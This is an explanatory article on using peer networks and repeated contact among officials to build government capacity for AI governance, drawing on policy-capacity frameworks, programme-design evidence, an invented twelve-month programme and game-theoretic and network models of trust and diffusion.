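# Peer networks and repeated engagement as ways to build government capacity for AI governance

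## Government capacity, peer learning and the claim that links them

Governments, foundations and international bodies use peer networks and repeated engagement to try to make officials better at governing artificial intelligence (AI). A peer network is a group of officials with similar responsibilities, usually from different governments, who stay in contact beyond a single event. Repeated engagement means planned contact among the same people over months or years. The sponsors hope that the officials' governments will gain governance capacity, meaning the skills, procedures, resources and authority needed to make, apply and revise rules for AI. The approach predates its use for AI. Budget officials, auditors and anti-corruption prosecutors have had such networks for well over a decade, and most of the strong evidence comes from fields other than AI.

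### One incident, nine kinds of capacity

Suppose a hospital group warns a health ministry that the AI system ranking its emergency patients has been placing some of the sickest last since an update ten days ago. The company that built the system is abroad, and hospitals in two neighbouring countries also use it. The ministry has perhaps a day to decide whether to order every hospital to switch the system off, which would lengthen the queues.

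To decide well, the ministry needs people who understand the system at least well enough to tell a fault from a run of bad luck. It needs a procedure that establishes in advance who may decide, and the legal power to demand the company's records and order a shutdown. It also needs someone abroad to call, such as a regulator in a neighboring country who saw the same fault last month.

The policy scholars Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett offer a way to sort these needs. They define policy capacity as the skills and resources that governments bring to policy-making, and they divide it into three types of skill. Analytical capacity is the ability to find out what is happening and what would help. Operational capacity is the ability to organise staff and money to do it, and political capacity is the ability to win and keep the support that the work requires. Each type exists at three levels,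 which are the individual official, the organisation, and the whole system of parliament, courts, agencies and public around it. This gives nine kinds of capacity, and the hospital incident created a need for each of them.

| | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A staff member who can read the system's logs | A duty officer who has run an emergency before | A director who can keep the minister's backing as the queues grow |
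| Organisation | A unit with the hospitals' data and the means to test the system | A written incident procedure, a budget and a night rota | Good standing with hospital managers and other ministries |
| System | Universities to consult, and hospitals that report faults routinely | A clear division of tasks among agencies, and an agreement with foreign regulators to share reports | A law that allows a shutdown, and a public that believes the ministry |

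The call abroad could belong in the top or bottom row of this grid. It belongs in the top row if it depends on one official having a colleague's number, and that connection is lost when the official changes jobs. An agreement between the two governments to share incident reports would put it in the bottom row, and the arrangement can outlast both officials.

Wu, Ramesh and Howlett argue that policies often fail because governments attend to some of the nine components and neglect others. For example, an engineer who finds the fault on Friday night can do little if the ministry has no power to order a shutdown. Programmes that work through people, such as courses and meetings, act directly on the top row only. A parliament has to give the ministry its legal powers. Talking with foreign colleagues can at most teach officials what such a law should contain and help them argue for it.

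The grid works better as a checklist than as a tool for measuring capacity. *Policy capacity mechanisms for addressing complex place-based sustainability challenges* (2023) uses the same nine dimensions to sort capacity-building initiatives in a different field. But the literature review *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity* found that scholars do not agree on what capacity is or how to measure it, so two evaluations that both report "more capacity" may have measured different things.

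### Training, peer learning, peer networks and peer review

In training, an outside expert teaches officials something they don't know, such as why a ranking system can fail after an update. In peer learning, officials learn from one another's experience. *Mapping peer learning initiatives in public sector reforms in development* (Andrews and Manning, 2015) defines it as the exchange of practical insight among practitioners who have some responsibility for designing reforms. That insight covers both the technical options and the tactics for carrying them out, which textbooks usually leave out. For example, a neighbouring regulator might tell a health ministry that a company ignored two letters but quickly answered a third that was copied to its insurer.

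A peer network keeps such officials in touch after the meeting ends. It can grow into what the learning theorist Etienne Wenger calls a community of practice, whose members share a field of work, do things together and build a common stock of stories, tools and ways of addressing recurring problems.

Peer review assesses governments rather than individuals. Pagani's *Peer Review*, a paper on the practice of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it as states systematically examining and assessing another state's performance to help it improve its policy-making. The OECD points out that the reviewers will later face the same questions themselves. Conzelmann's *Peer reviews* (2023) explains that a review can work through collective learning, but also through pressure from peers and the public. Pressure may change a country's policy without teaching any official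 how to do anything new. Andrews and Manning give the example of PISA, the OECD's international survey of school pupils, which aims to stimulate national debate and policy change through comparison but has no link to what individual officials learn.

A finding that peer review influenced a government is therefore weak evidence for peer learning. Programme labels do little to distinguish the two. Andrews and Manning found the word "peer" applied to informal communities, structured benchmarking between countries, and events at which donors mostly lectured.

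### Why AI might suit peer learning, and why it might not

The case for learning from peers rather than experts comes largely from development work. Reforms are hard to observe from outside, and reformers have an incentive to describe what a new law requires rather than what clerks and inspectors do, so the public record makes reforms look more successful than they are. Officials who have lived through a reform know which parts of it worked, and much of that knowledge is never written down. Andrews and Manning trace the popularity of peer learning to this reasoning and to disappointment with standard solutions from outside experts.

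AI seems to fit the argument because its rules are new. Vietnam's first AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, so the officials who apply it have had only months of practice. In Africa, separate AI legislation was still at an early stage when Okolo and Raji (2026) wrote *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, which counted about 13 countries with strategies or draft policies as of July 2025. Officials in such countries are unlikely to find an experienced colleague in their own office, so they have good reason to look abroad.

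Written guidance also ages quickly. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, released its first report in July 2026 and plans to update it through the year because the field moves so fast, according to the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) summary *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines but noted that people have rarely tested whether they work (The Next Web, 2026), while a colleague who has tried to apply one can at least say where it failed.

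The novelty of AI can also limit peer learning. If hardly any ministry has handled a serious AI incident, officials may have little experience to share. They may then exchange plans instead of results and become more confident in untested rules. Officials with the same job title may also have different powers in practice. A regulator in a country that hosts a large AI company can summon its managers, while one in a country that only buys the product may struggle to get a reply. A network could therefore spread unsuitable rules as efficiently as suitable ones. Okolo and Raji report critics' concern that rules modelled on the European Union's will fit badly where economic conditions and the capacity to enforce them differ.

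Some arguments for "networks" in AI governance are about networks of institutions rather than peer networks of officials. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that many overlapping forums will suit the speed and uncertainty of AI development better than one central body, partly because overlapping efforts act as natural experiments. A network of such forums could adapt quickly even if the individual officials in it learned little from one another.

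### Who makes the claim for AI

Since 2025, several parts of the United Nations have called for building AI capacity through networks. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told African policy researchers that "we need a networked approach to capacity-building", according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building*. The examples that went with his remark were mostly shared data sets, common evaluation standards and joint investment, so the idea is broader than officials learning from one another. A UN network for AI capacity-building admitted its first 26 full members in July 2026.

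In *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, an October 2025 post for a United Nations University institute, Kumar listed four gaps in AI capacity: infrastructure, public literacy, science, and the understanding of policymakers, meaning the elected or appointed officials who draft, decide, negotiate or enforce public policy. She called the policymakers' gap the most crucial. Her post ends by inviting readers to enrol in a course she helps teach, so she has a stake in this argument.

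The OECD's version is more practical. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026 on a policy toolkit intended partly to support peer learning across countries. The Southeast Asian officials attending wanted to know how to choose priorities, how to get ministries to coordinate and in what order to do things. Another government's experience could plausibly help with those questions more than a further statement of principles would.

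Much of this advocacy supports only the claim that governments need capacity, which is hard to dispute. The contested claim is that bringing officials together repeatedly gives their governments more capacity than they would otherwise have had. *Vietnam strengthens inter-regional cooperation on enhancing AI capabilities* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026) reports that Tran Trung Tinh, a deputy minister of science and technology in Vietnam, argued in October 2026 that a good policy framework is not enough where a country lacks people, infrastructure, money or access to training. He may well be right, but a peer network cannot supply infrastructure or money.

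### From contact to institutional change

Five links connect a workshop in Bangkok to better work at a health ministry. Officials have to meet (contact) and come to trust one another enough to talk about failures (trust). Each has to learn something usable (individual learning). Colleagues at the home institution, meaning the ministry, regulator or parliament that sent the official, then have to adopt what was learned or build it into procedures (transfer). Finally, the institution has to become able to do something it could not do before (institutional change).

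Andrews and Manning draw a similar sequence as an hourglass. The wide top is the convenor, the body that selects the participants, runs the meetings and usually raises the money. Its conferences and working groups may span a continent. The narrow neck is where individuals stay in contact and learn from one another. The base is wide because the aim is to change a whole sector or country through what those individuals have learned and taken home.

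They illustrate the lower half with an imagined group of five participants. Three go home and tell nobody. One tells a colleague, who passes the lesson to four more people, and another teaches four people directly. The programme reaches nine people beyond the original five, all through two participants. If either of the two leaves for another job before sharing the lesson, about half of that additional reach is lost.

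Losses also build up along the chain. Suppose, in an invented example, that 40 officials attend and six in ten of those at each stage reach the next. Then 24 come to trust their colleagues, about 14 learn something usable, about nine pass it on, and about five see their institution change. Five better-prepared ministries might be an excellent result for one network, but an evaluator who counts only the 40 attendees will miss the losses at each stage.

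The hourglass model is a hypothesis, and Andrews and Manning say they do not know whether its steps "really are causally connected". The order could also differ in practice. An official may learn a lot from a frank talk with a near-stranger, without first building trust. A ministry may decide on a reform before it sends someone abroad to find out how others did it.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Contact is the easiest to show, using attendance lists and records of whether the same people came back. Qazinform's *Balancing AI efficiency and public interest discussed by civil servants* (2026) reports that more than 40 officials and practitioners from twelve countries compared their experience of AI at a workshop in Tbilisi in June 2026, which establishes only contact. Convenors tend to measure what is easy to count. Over 80% of the programmes that Andrews and Manning mapped reported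 events and attendance, while about 20% assessed whether training carried over. According to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN panel's later brief on AI capacity also cautions that training numbers are an incomplete measure.

Trust shows in what officials do between meetings, such as whether a duty officer calls a neighbouring regulator without asking the convenor for an introduction, and whether that regulator admits what went wrong. Ratings of how much participants enjoyed the programme are a poor substitute. Individual learning needs to be tested. Participants and similar officials who did not attend could work through the same mock incident before the programme and again some months after it.

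Learning from a peer exchange has transferred to an institution when colleagues who did not take part change how they work, for example when night staff start using a checklist that one official brought back. The Effective Institutions Platform, an international partnership that promotes peer learning, concedes that it is difficult to assess how practitioners use such learning in their institutions, and harder still to trace any wider impact.

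Institutional change would mean that the ministry has a procedure, a budget line or a legal power that it used to lack, and that it handles the next incident better as a result. It is difficult to establish how much of the change the programme caused. Participants may already differ from other officials when the programme begins, and an evaluator can easily mistake this selection effect for the programme's result. For example, a ministry that can spare a capable official for two years of meetings may have been about to write an incident procedure anyway. To separate the programme's effect from the selection effect, an evaluator has to compare participating ministries with similar ones that sent nobody.

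## How a peer-learning programme for officials is organised

Before participants meet, the convenor makes choices that affect whether lessons reach their home institutions. The biggest choice is what kind of programme to run. *Lessons Harvesting* (Ørnemark, 2020), a discussion paper for the Effective Institutions Platform, compares three arrangements, drawing on the experience of five organisations that support peer exchanges. These organisations worked with groups such as civil servants in Central Asia, finance ministries in Africa and county treasuries in Kenya, but not with AI officials.

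| | Open knowledge platform | Small group with a shared problem | One-to-one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any official with an interest in the topic | A few selected officials who do similar work in similar settings | Two institutions that an intermediary has brought together |
| Choice of problem | The convenor surveys members and picks topics with broad appeal | The group works on one specific problem within a wider reform | One institution asks for help, and the intermediary looks for another that can give it |
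| Frequency of meetings | Occasional workshops, webinars and study tours, which members join as they wish | Repeated meetings with a facilitator, often within a short project | Frequent contact over a long period, some of it without the intermediary |
| Responsibility for transfer | Each participant, using their own means | Mostly the participants, since budgets rarely cover work at home | Both institutions, with the intermediary's help |

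The Astana Civil Service Hub in Kazakhstan runs an open platform. It asks governments which topics interest them, compiles case studies and discusses them at workshops. It can react quickly. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, its members shared more than 15 cases online. But the Hub has no mandate to follow what officials do with a case at home, and it avoids asking for reports because civil servants in hierarchical ministries would see them as red tape.

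A small group can discuss a subject in more depth, but it often runs out of time. The Centre for Economic Governance, a Kenyan non-governmental organisation, brought together staff from five county treasuries that wanted to collect more of their own revenue. It had a grant of USD 20,000 for six months, and the counties paid for their own participation. According to Ørnemark, that was too little time and money to find out systematically what changed in the treasuries.

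One-to-one matching takes the most preparation. The city of Ulaanbaatar wanted help with a training strategy, so LOGIN Asia, a network for local governance, paired it with a training institute for local government in Kerala, India. After visiting Kerala, the city's team concluded that a strategy would achieve little without other preparations. Advisers had already told the city this many times.

Matching requires a partner that has already solved the problem, and for AI there may not be one yet. A small group can at least pool its members' partial solutions. An open platform is useful earlier, when a convenor still needs to find out who is working on what.

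### Forming the group

Andrews and Manning use their hourglass model to divide the organiser's work into four stages: forming the group, turning its meetings into lasting contacts between individuals, turning those contacts into practical learning, and applying the learning at scale. Most of the 52 programmes they mapped invited organisations and let them decide whom to send. A ministry may then choose by job title or internal politics, and two "heads of AI policy" may have little to discuss if one writes strategies and the other inspects hospitals.

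People who have learned from peers tend to want a closer match. In Andrews and Manning's non-representative survey of 84 people, 60% described their peers as specifically matched individuals, and respondents most wanted to share problems, goals and tasks with their peers. A convenor who cannot choose the participants can still pair them using a short questionnaire about their work.

Often the first sign of poor selection is that a ministry sends a junior substitute to the second meeting in place of its member. The substitute cannot commit the ministry to anything, and the other members have to explain themselves again to someone they don't know. The convenor should then call the ministry to find out why, since the member may have had a busy week, or a director may never have thought the topic worth an official's time.

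A programme can bring together officials of the same rank or of different ranks. Officials can speak more freely when nobody's superior is listening. *Advancing evidence-informed policymaking in Africa*, by the African Institute for Development Policy (AFIDEP), also suggests that officials are more open to new approaches from trusted government peers whom they regard as equals. However, in a group of junior specialists, nobody may have the authority to try the ideas they learn about. The Kenyan treasuries sent technical staff together with their managers, and the convenor reported that this sped up decisions about new approaches. If managers in a mixed group answer questions put to their technical staff, separate sessions for the two ranks can help.

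Inviting one official per institution leaves room for more countries, but inviting two or three protects the programme against staff turnover. Colleagues who heard the same accounts can also support each other when they argue for a change at home. However, officials who attend as a team can keep to themselves.

### From group meetings to individual contacts

Over 60% of the mapped programmes used large meetings, but few paired participants afterwards. The International Monetary Fund's technical assistance centres in Africa ran one programme that narrowed the group in steps. Delegates from countries with low growth met in Mauritius in November 2014, and a smaller set of delegations met in Senegal three months later. A still smaller group of comparable countries then continued together, with plans for site visits and joint work.

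Meeting online is cheap and suits people who already know each other. In their *How-to guide on peer-to-peer learning*, written with Kenya's Council of Governors, Boral-Rolland and Ørnemark (2023) recommend online meetings for maintaining contact, but note that they demand little of participants unless the facilitator adds group exercises. They prefer in-person workshops. Visiting a colleague's office also shows things that a video call doesn't, such as how many people actually work on the incident desk. The practical compromise is to meet in person first and use calls between visits.

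For those calls and messages, Andrews and Manning suggest tools that participants already use, such as WhatsApp. AI officials may need to be more careful, because their ministries' security rules could forbid discussing incidents on such apps. A group chat that contains only the convenor's announcements is a bad sign. Convenors may also have mixed feelings about participants contacting each other independently. Andrews and Manning point out that convenors need funding and visibility, while much useful learning may happen outside the meetings that carry their name.

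Confidentiality rules matter at this stage because the most useful stories are often embarrassing. Government Partnerships International, a British body that supports partnerships between UK institutions and counterparts abroad, told Ørnemark that officials from governments with a strong focus on compliance may be more afraid of being punished for pointing out weaknesses. The Chatham House Rule, a common safeguard, lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It gives little protection in a small group on AI, because if only one of ten countries has had a ranking system fail in its hospitals, people at home can guess who told the story.

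A stricter rule against repeating anything outside the room would protect the speaker but would also stop the others from using the lesson. To avoid this, the presenter could approve a short written version for members to take home. The group should also find out in advance what its members cannot legally share, such as a company's confidential test results. Members who show the same slides they would show at a public conference don't yet trust the rule.

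### From contacts to practical learning

Trust alone does not produce results if a partnership becomes an echo chamber or its members cannot challenge each other, according to the Effective Institutions Platform's *Measures of mutuality and trust-based learning between peers* (2020). The same note describes a group of civil-society and research organisations that had committed to learning together without specifying what they would learn about. They struggled to plan joint work, and weak facilitation and unclear leadership made it worse. They did better when they reviewed one another's internal procedures for learning. Because no funding depended on the outcome, they could be critical, and the reviews often led to concrete improvements.

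A convenor needs a question narrow enough for officials to compare their answers, such as "Who may order a hospital to switch off a ranking system, and on what evidence?" A topic as broad as "Responsible AI in health" will produce speeches. For a 2009 meeting on business regulation, the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, chose four topics on which most participating countries were already working or needed to improve. It left out insolvency and investor protection, although it considered them important, so that participants would take away specific advice. Boral-Rolland and Ørnemark describe a simpler method, in which officials write their problems and attempted solutions on sticky notes and look for overlaps.

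Peer learning is better suited than expert lectures to problems whose solutions depend on local conditions and require some trial and error. A lecture is the quickest way to convey something already known, and Boral-Rolland and Ørnemark accept that other forms of technical assistance can work for simple problems.

A session can start from a participant's own case instead of a lecture. *Tools for Knowledge and Learning*, a toolkit from the London development think tank ODI, describes a format called a peer assist, in which a team explains the context and history of its problem to colleagues, who give advice while there is still time to use it. ODI recommends a mix of ranks, as long as people have common ground and can speak openly, and suggests that outside experts might join after the colleagues have finished. The format is meant mostly for colleagues within one organisation, but ministries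 could use it with one another.

The order of speakers matters because officials tend to direct their questions to an expert who speaks first instead of to one another. Leaving experts out altogether is risky with AI, because officials can agree on an explanation of a fault that an engineer would reject. Officials can also use case sessions to show off their successes. A convenor should worry if a session ends without anyone asking for a document or naming something they would now do differently.

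Joint work gives participants a reason to be in contact. In Andrews and Manning's survey, 69% of respondents called joint activities an important part of their learning, but only a third of the programmes offered any. For example, two ministries could draft a single incident form and try it in both countries. It also helps if organisers don't decide beforehand who will teach whom. An official from the UK's statistics office went to Rwanda to review its civil registration system, saw that it cost far less than the one Britain was building, and came home with different ideas about the British system.

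### Applying the learning at home

By this stage, participants are back at work and facing a backlog of email. Respondents to Andrews and Manning's survey described "peer contracts", in which officials and their organisations promise to attend, stay in touch and apply what they learn. Nobody can enforce these contracts, but the convenor can use them to remind participants of what they promised. They are more useful when they are specific. Five respondents advised agreeing on how learning will be transferred to the organisation before any official joins, including the time off, the money and the colleagues who should benefit. Boral-Rolland and Ørnemark also suggest that each institution name someone to track what happens to the new practice.

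A commitment signed by a minister may have little effect if the head of the participant's unit never hears of it and keeps calling the participant out of sessions for urgent work. Regular reports to the employer can prevent this, and a few survey respondents said their organisations needed such reassurance. But too many reports would bring back the bureaucracy that worried the hub in Astana.

Political change is harder to guard against. Boral-Rolland and Ørnemark warn that in Kenya, where counties hold elections every five years, a new governor may want to overhaul a predecessor's flagship programme. They advise convenors to win over career civil servants, who stay on when governors change.

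Participants also need allies in other ministries. The Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative, which connects finance ministries, was criticised for paying less attention to its members' relations with the rest of their governments. A health official who returns with a plan for AI incidents will probably need the digital ministry's consent, so inviting someone from that ministry to one session may achieve more than another foreign visit.

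Some programmes plan how to spread their lessons. A programme for local governments in Bangladesh enrolled teams and held events to share what they learned, including a national workshop in October 2008 that drew more than 300 people. In Kyrgyzstan, finance officials in a regional network noticed that its lessons were not reaching local governments, so they set up a national version with World Bank help. It ran 11 study tours for over 100 local representatives. These attendance figures don't show whether local governments used the lessons.

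Supporting members after the last session costs little compared with the programme itself, but the convenor's grant has often ended by then. Without somebody to arrange calls and visits, members may lose touch. That may not matter if they came for a narrow technical skill, but if they came to change how a ministry works, the convenor has reason to worry when the last session ends with no follow-up call scheduled.

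### A constructed example: twelve months, 20 officials, ten countries

In this fictitious example, a regional organisation invites ten health ministries to work on one question: how to respond when an AI system in a hospital fails. Each ministry sends two officials, one who handles incidents and one who can change procedures. The convenor interviews all 20 beforehand and pairs the countries.

| Month | Activity | Hours per participant |
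|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three-day workshop in person, where members agree on confidentiality and discuss the first two countries' cases | 21 |
| 2–5 | Each month, one country's case online (two hours) and a call with the partner country (one hour) | 12 |
| 6 | Two-day visit, with one country in each pair as host | 14 |
| 7–8 | Monthly case and call | 6 |
| 9 | Two-day return visit | 14 |
| 10–11 | Monthly case and call | 6 |
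| 12 | Two-day workshop in person, where each country presents its new procedure and what went wrong when staff tried it | 14 |
| Throughout | At home: preparing a case (5), briefing colleagues (6), drafting and trying a procedure (20) | 31 |
| **Total** | | **118** |

Every country presents one case. The programme takes each person about three working weeks, plus up to three trips abroad. Members spend 87 hours with one another, 63 of them in person. A ministry with only three people working on AI may be unable to spare two of them, which is one way a programme ends up with the better-staffed ministries.

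Having two officials per country is mainly a precaution against turnover. If one official in five changes jobs during the year, a programme with one official per country will on average lose its link to two of the ten countries. With two per country, the average falls to 0.4, because the programme loses a country only if both officials leave. This figure holds only if they leave independently, but a reorganisation could easily move both at once.

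All ten ministries accept a replacement rule before the start:

- If a member changes jobs in the first six months, the ministry has 30 days to name a successor with the same duties and authority. The successor talks to the departing member and the partner country before joining a session.
- From month seven there are no replacements. By then the group has discussed six of the ten cases, and the remaining colleague represents the country alone. If both have left, the partner country joins another pair.
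- A ministry that cannot send its member to a session leaves the seat empty and does not send a substitute.
- A member who moves to another public post may stay in the group chat. A member who joins an AI company leaves it immediately, since other members' cases may concern that company or its competitors.

In month three, the convenor asks whether each pair has held its two calls without a reminder. If a pair has skipped both, its members get new partners before anyone pays for the visits in month six. After the final workshop, the convenor funds two more calls, in months 15 and 18, and asks for a member to host each one. If nobody volunteers to host the second, the convenor lets the group end.

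## Why repeated contact might build capacity, in theory

A ministry that joined the twelve-month programme in the example above would give up about six working weeks of its two officials' time, so it needs a reason to expect more from a year of contact than from a good report or a single conference. Social scientists have suggested several reasons, often in work on other subjects, such as diamond merchants, company managers or riots. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and a convenor can check for most of them.

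### What practitioners know and reports leave out

Much of what peers can offer is tacit knowledge, which officials have learned from carrying out a reform but never written down. This knowledge may be most useful before a ministry has chosen a solution. In Sierra Leone, for example, government staff moved between posts very quickly. According to research that Andrews and Manning cite, this served politicians well, because senior administrators who gained power and information might have stopped them from steering goods and services to favoured groups. An outside adviser might see poor management and recommend longer postings, while a colleague who had worked in such a system could say who would block the change. Andrews and Manning also expect officials to learn how to negotiate with superiors and other departments, and perhaps how to build a coalition inside the bureaucracy. But they found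 little empirical work on such coalitions, and their own study looked at a single point in time, so it could not show whether participants acquired these political skills.

Experience can also mislead. An official who switched off a faulty ranking system and saw no patients harmed afterwards does not know what would have happened if the system had stayed on. Learning from experience works better when several members have handled similar cases and can compare the results. It fails if the experienced members won't describe honestly what happened, and officials may have as much reason to make a reform sound better than it was in a meeting as in a report.

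### Why officials might admit failures to each other

This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by letting the other down, but both do worse if both do so. Suppose two officials meet to discuss incidents. Each can give a candid account of a failure or hold back and present a polished success. The invented numbers below show what the official named on the left gains from one meeting.

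| | Colleague is candid | Colleague holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Official is candid** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Official holds back** | T = 6 | P = 1 |

T, the temptation, is what an official gets for listening to a candid colleague and giving nothing away. R, the reward, is what each gets when both are candid, and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both hold back. S is what an official gets for admitting a failure and hearing nothing useful in return. If the officials will never meet again, each does better by holding back, whether the colleague is candid (6 instead of 4) or not (1 instead of 0). Both therefore hold back and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each.

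Now suppose that after every meeting there is a probability w that the two will meet again. Each is candid until the other holds back, and then never again. An official who stays candid can expect R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). One who holds back gets T once and P at every later meeting, or T + wP/(1 − w). Candour pays at least as well if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4.

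If each official has a 60% chance of staying in post for a year, and they leave independently, the chance that both stay is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With yearly meetings, candour is then worth 6.25 over the whole relationship and holding back about 6.56, so the meetings are slightly too infrequent to sustain candour. If the officials meet every quarter, the chance of another meeting rises to the fourth root of 0.36, or about 0.77. Candour is then worth about 17.7 and holding back about 9.4. The longest gap between meetings that would sustain candour is a little under eleven months. With the lower turnover in the twelve-month example, where one official in five leaves each year, the chance that both stay is 0.64, so yearly meetings would be enough.

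The threshold also depends on how much speakers lose by being candid. If a reliable confidentiality rule raised R from 4 to 5, the threshold would fall to 0.2 and yearly meetings would be frequent enough at either rate of turnover. If the failures were so embarrassing that R fell to 2, the threshold would rise to 0.8, and even quarterly meetings would fall slightly short at the higher rate. A convenor who can't reduce turnover can therefore still protect speakers better or schedule more meetings.

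This model has no time discounting, so a lesson next year is worth as much as one today. An impatient official would need a higher chance of meeting again. The model also treats the risk of leaving as constant and gives every meeting the same value, although members who meet often may run out of new things to share. Finally, it assumes that neither official knows which meeting will be the last. If both know that the workshop in month 12 is their last meeting, they have no reason to be candid there. They then have no reason to be candid at the meeting before it, and so on back to the first. Calls after the official end, such as those in months 15 and 18 of the example, help only if members are unsure whether more will follow.

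The officials must also be able to tell whether a colleague has been candid. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game. The winner was a simple strategy called tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that this strategy is weak when players make mistakes or misread each other's moves. For example, a regulator may say nothing about a company's test results because the law forbids it, and a colleague may think the regulator is holding back and go quiet in return.

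Even if every condition holds, repeated meetings only make trust possible. Two officials who present polished slides at their first meeting can keep doing so for ten years, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. Someone has to risk being candid first, so a convenor has good reason to open with a volunteer who has a real failure to describe.

### Dense groups and the people who connect them

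Officials can punish dishonesty more effectively as a group whose members all know one another than they can in pairs. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) describes diamond merchants in New York who hand one another bags of valuable stones to inspect in private, with no insurance against theft. They can do this because they belong to one close community, and a merchant who cheated would lose family, religious and community ties. Coleman uses the term "closure" for networks whose members are connected to one another in this way. If one official in such a network misleads a colleague, the members can respond together, and the official's reputation suffers throughout the group. A colleague whom the other members don't know would have to respond alone.

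Closure especially helps with turnover. In the two-person game, an official who holds back escapes any consequences if the colleague leaves. In a dense group, the remaining members can warn the colleague's successor, so facing consequences depends mainly on whether the official who held back stays in post. The probability of staying is 0.6 a year in the example, which is above the threshold even for yearly meetings.

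Dense groups also have drawbacks. Coleman notes that strong norms can discourage useful innovation along with harmful behaviour. Groups that pass on warnings can also pass on unfair ones. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt (2000) says that in his own research closure was associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust.

Burt focuses mainly on the gaps between groups, which he calls structural holes. Information circulates within a group before it reaches others, so someone with contacts in several groups hears about more things, and hears about them earlier. He illustrates this with two people, James and Robert, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. James's contacts connect him only to people in his own group, while Robert's reach into three groups, and almost half of the network's indirect connections run through him. Burt builds partly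 on sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument about the strength of weak ties, that acquaintances often bring more new information than close friends because they move in different circles.

Ten health ministries that talk only to one another may keep hearing about the same few incidents. A member who also knew aviation regulators could tell the group how those regulators persuade companies to report near misses. Burt concludes that connections between otherwise separate groups are the source of new value, and that close ties within a group can be essential to making use of it. This suggests a close-knit peer network in which some members keep strong connections elsewhere. The arrangement fails if those members leave, or if the group dismisses anything from outside.

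Burt's best data concern senior managers and organisations, and the advantage he describes is one that some people have over others. A broker can benefit from keeping two groups apart or from telling each a different story. In a peer network, the convenor is often the broker, because at first it may be the only one who knows everybody. It can make itself less important by introducing members to one another. Researchers have also tested statistically whether network ties influence governments, which is a different question from whether managers benefit from them.

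### How many colleagues have to change first

An official who has learned something useful still has to persuade their office to use it. Colleagues may hesitate to be the first to change a routine, particularly if they would take the blame for a mistake. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a way to think about this hesitation. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In its example of a crowd of 100 people who might riot, one person has a threshold of zero and will break a window unprompted, the next has a threshold of one, and so on up to 99. The first person sets off the second, those two set off the third, and eventually all 100 join in.

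Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is one with someone whose threshold is two. The first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer who inferred the members' attitudes from what happened would be badly wrong. In general, the share of people acting in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share acting now. The process stops when the share acting no longer changes.

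Suppose that a ministry has ten units of eight people, and that untrained staff start using a new incident checklist once three colleagues in their unit use it. If the ministry trains one person in each unit, only those ten people use the checklist. If it trains three people in one unit, the other five start using it too. With ten training places, the ministry could cover three units and train one person in a fourth, which would give it 25 users.

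A small team is vulnerable to turnover. If each of its three members independently has an 80% chance of still being in the unit when colleagues reach a decision, all three will be there only about half the time. Training a fourth person with the same chance of staying raises the probability that at least three remain to about 82%. But that training place is then unavailable to another unit or country, so a convenor has to choose between reaching many offices and having a better chance of changing a few.

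The argument fails where staff don't wait for one another. If a director can order everyone to use the checklist, one well-placed participant may be enough. The twelve-month programme relies on this, since one of the two officials from each ministry has the authority to change procedures. People in real offices also have different thresholds. In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a group to its distribution. Strong support for a checklist in a staff survey may therefore predict little about its use if everyone is waiting for somebody else. The number three is an assumption, and only field evidence on critical mass can show whether offices behave like this.

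### Expert communities and networks of agencies

Scholars of international relations have asked more broadly how ideas shared across borders change what governments do. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, describes epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values, beliefs about what causes problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

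These experts gain influence when governments cannot estimate the consequences of their choices, as with the ozone layer, and turn to people who can interpret the problem. The experts explain what is happening and what a government's interests are. Some of them gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, and their views can then outlast the crisis that brought them in. The issue's case studies of this process, which included whaling and nuclear arms control, compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not.

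A peer network of AI officials may not be an epistemic community. Its members may have the same job title but disagree about what makes an AI system dangerous and what evidence would settle the question. Even the banking regulators in one of the case studies differed from the epistemic communities in the others. Repeated meetings might bring officials' beliefs closer together, but Haas's theory mostly concerns experts who already agree.

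Political power also limits what experts can achieve. Haas draws on a study of economists who worked on the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War to conclude that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. By the same logic, a network might spread a common incident form but fail to make a company in a powerful country hand over its records. The research is also narrow. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later studies focused on groups of scientists and single cases.

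The international law scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997) argued that the state was separating into courts, regulators, ministries and legislatures that each dealt directly with their counterparts abroad. Barnett, Pevehouse and Raustiala (2021) observe in *The Modes of Global Governance* that scholars have since increasingly described global governance as moving from state-led organisations towards partnerships, networks and clubs.

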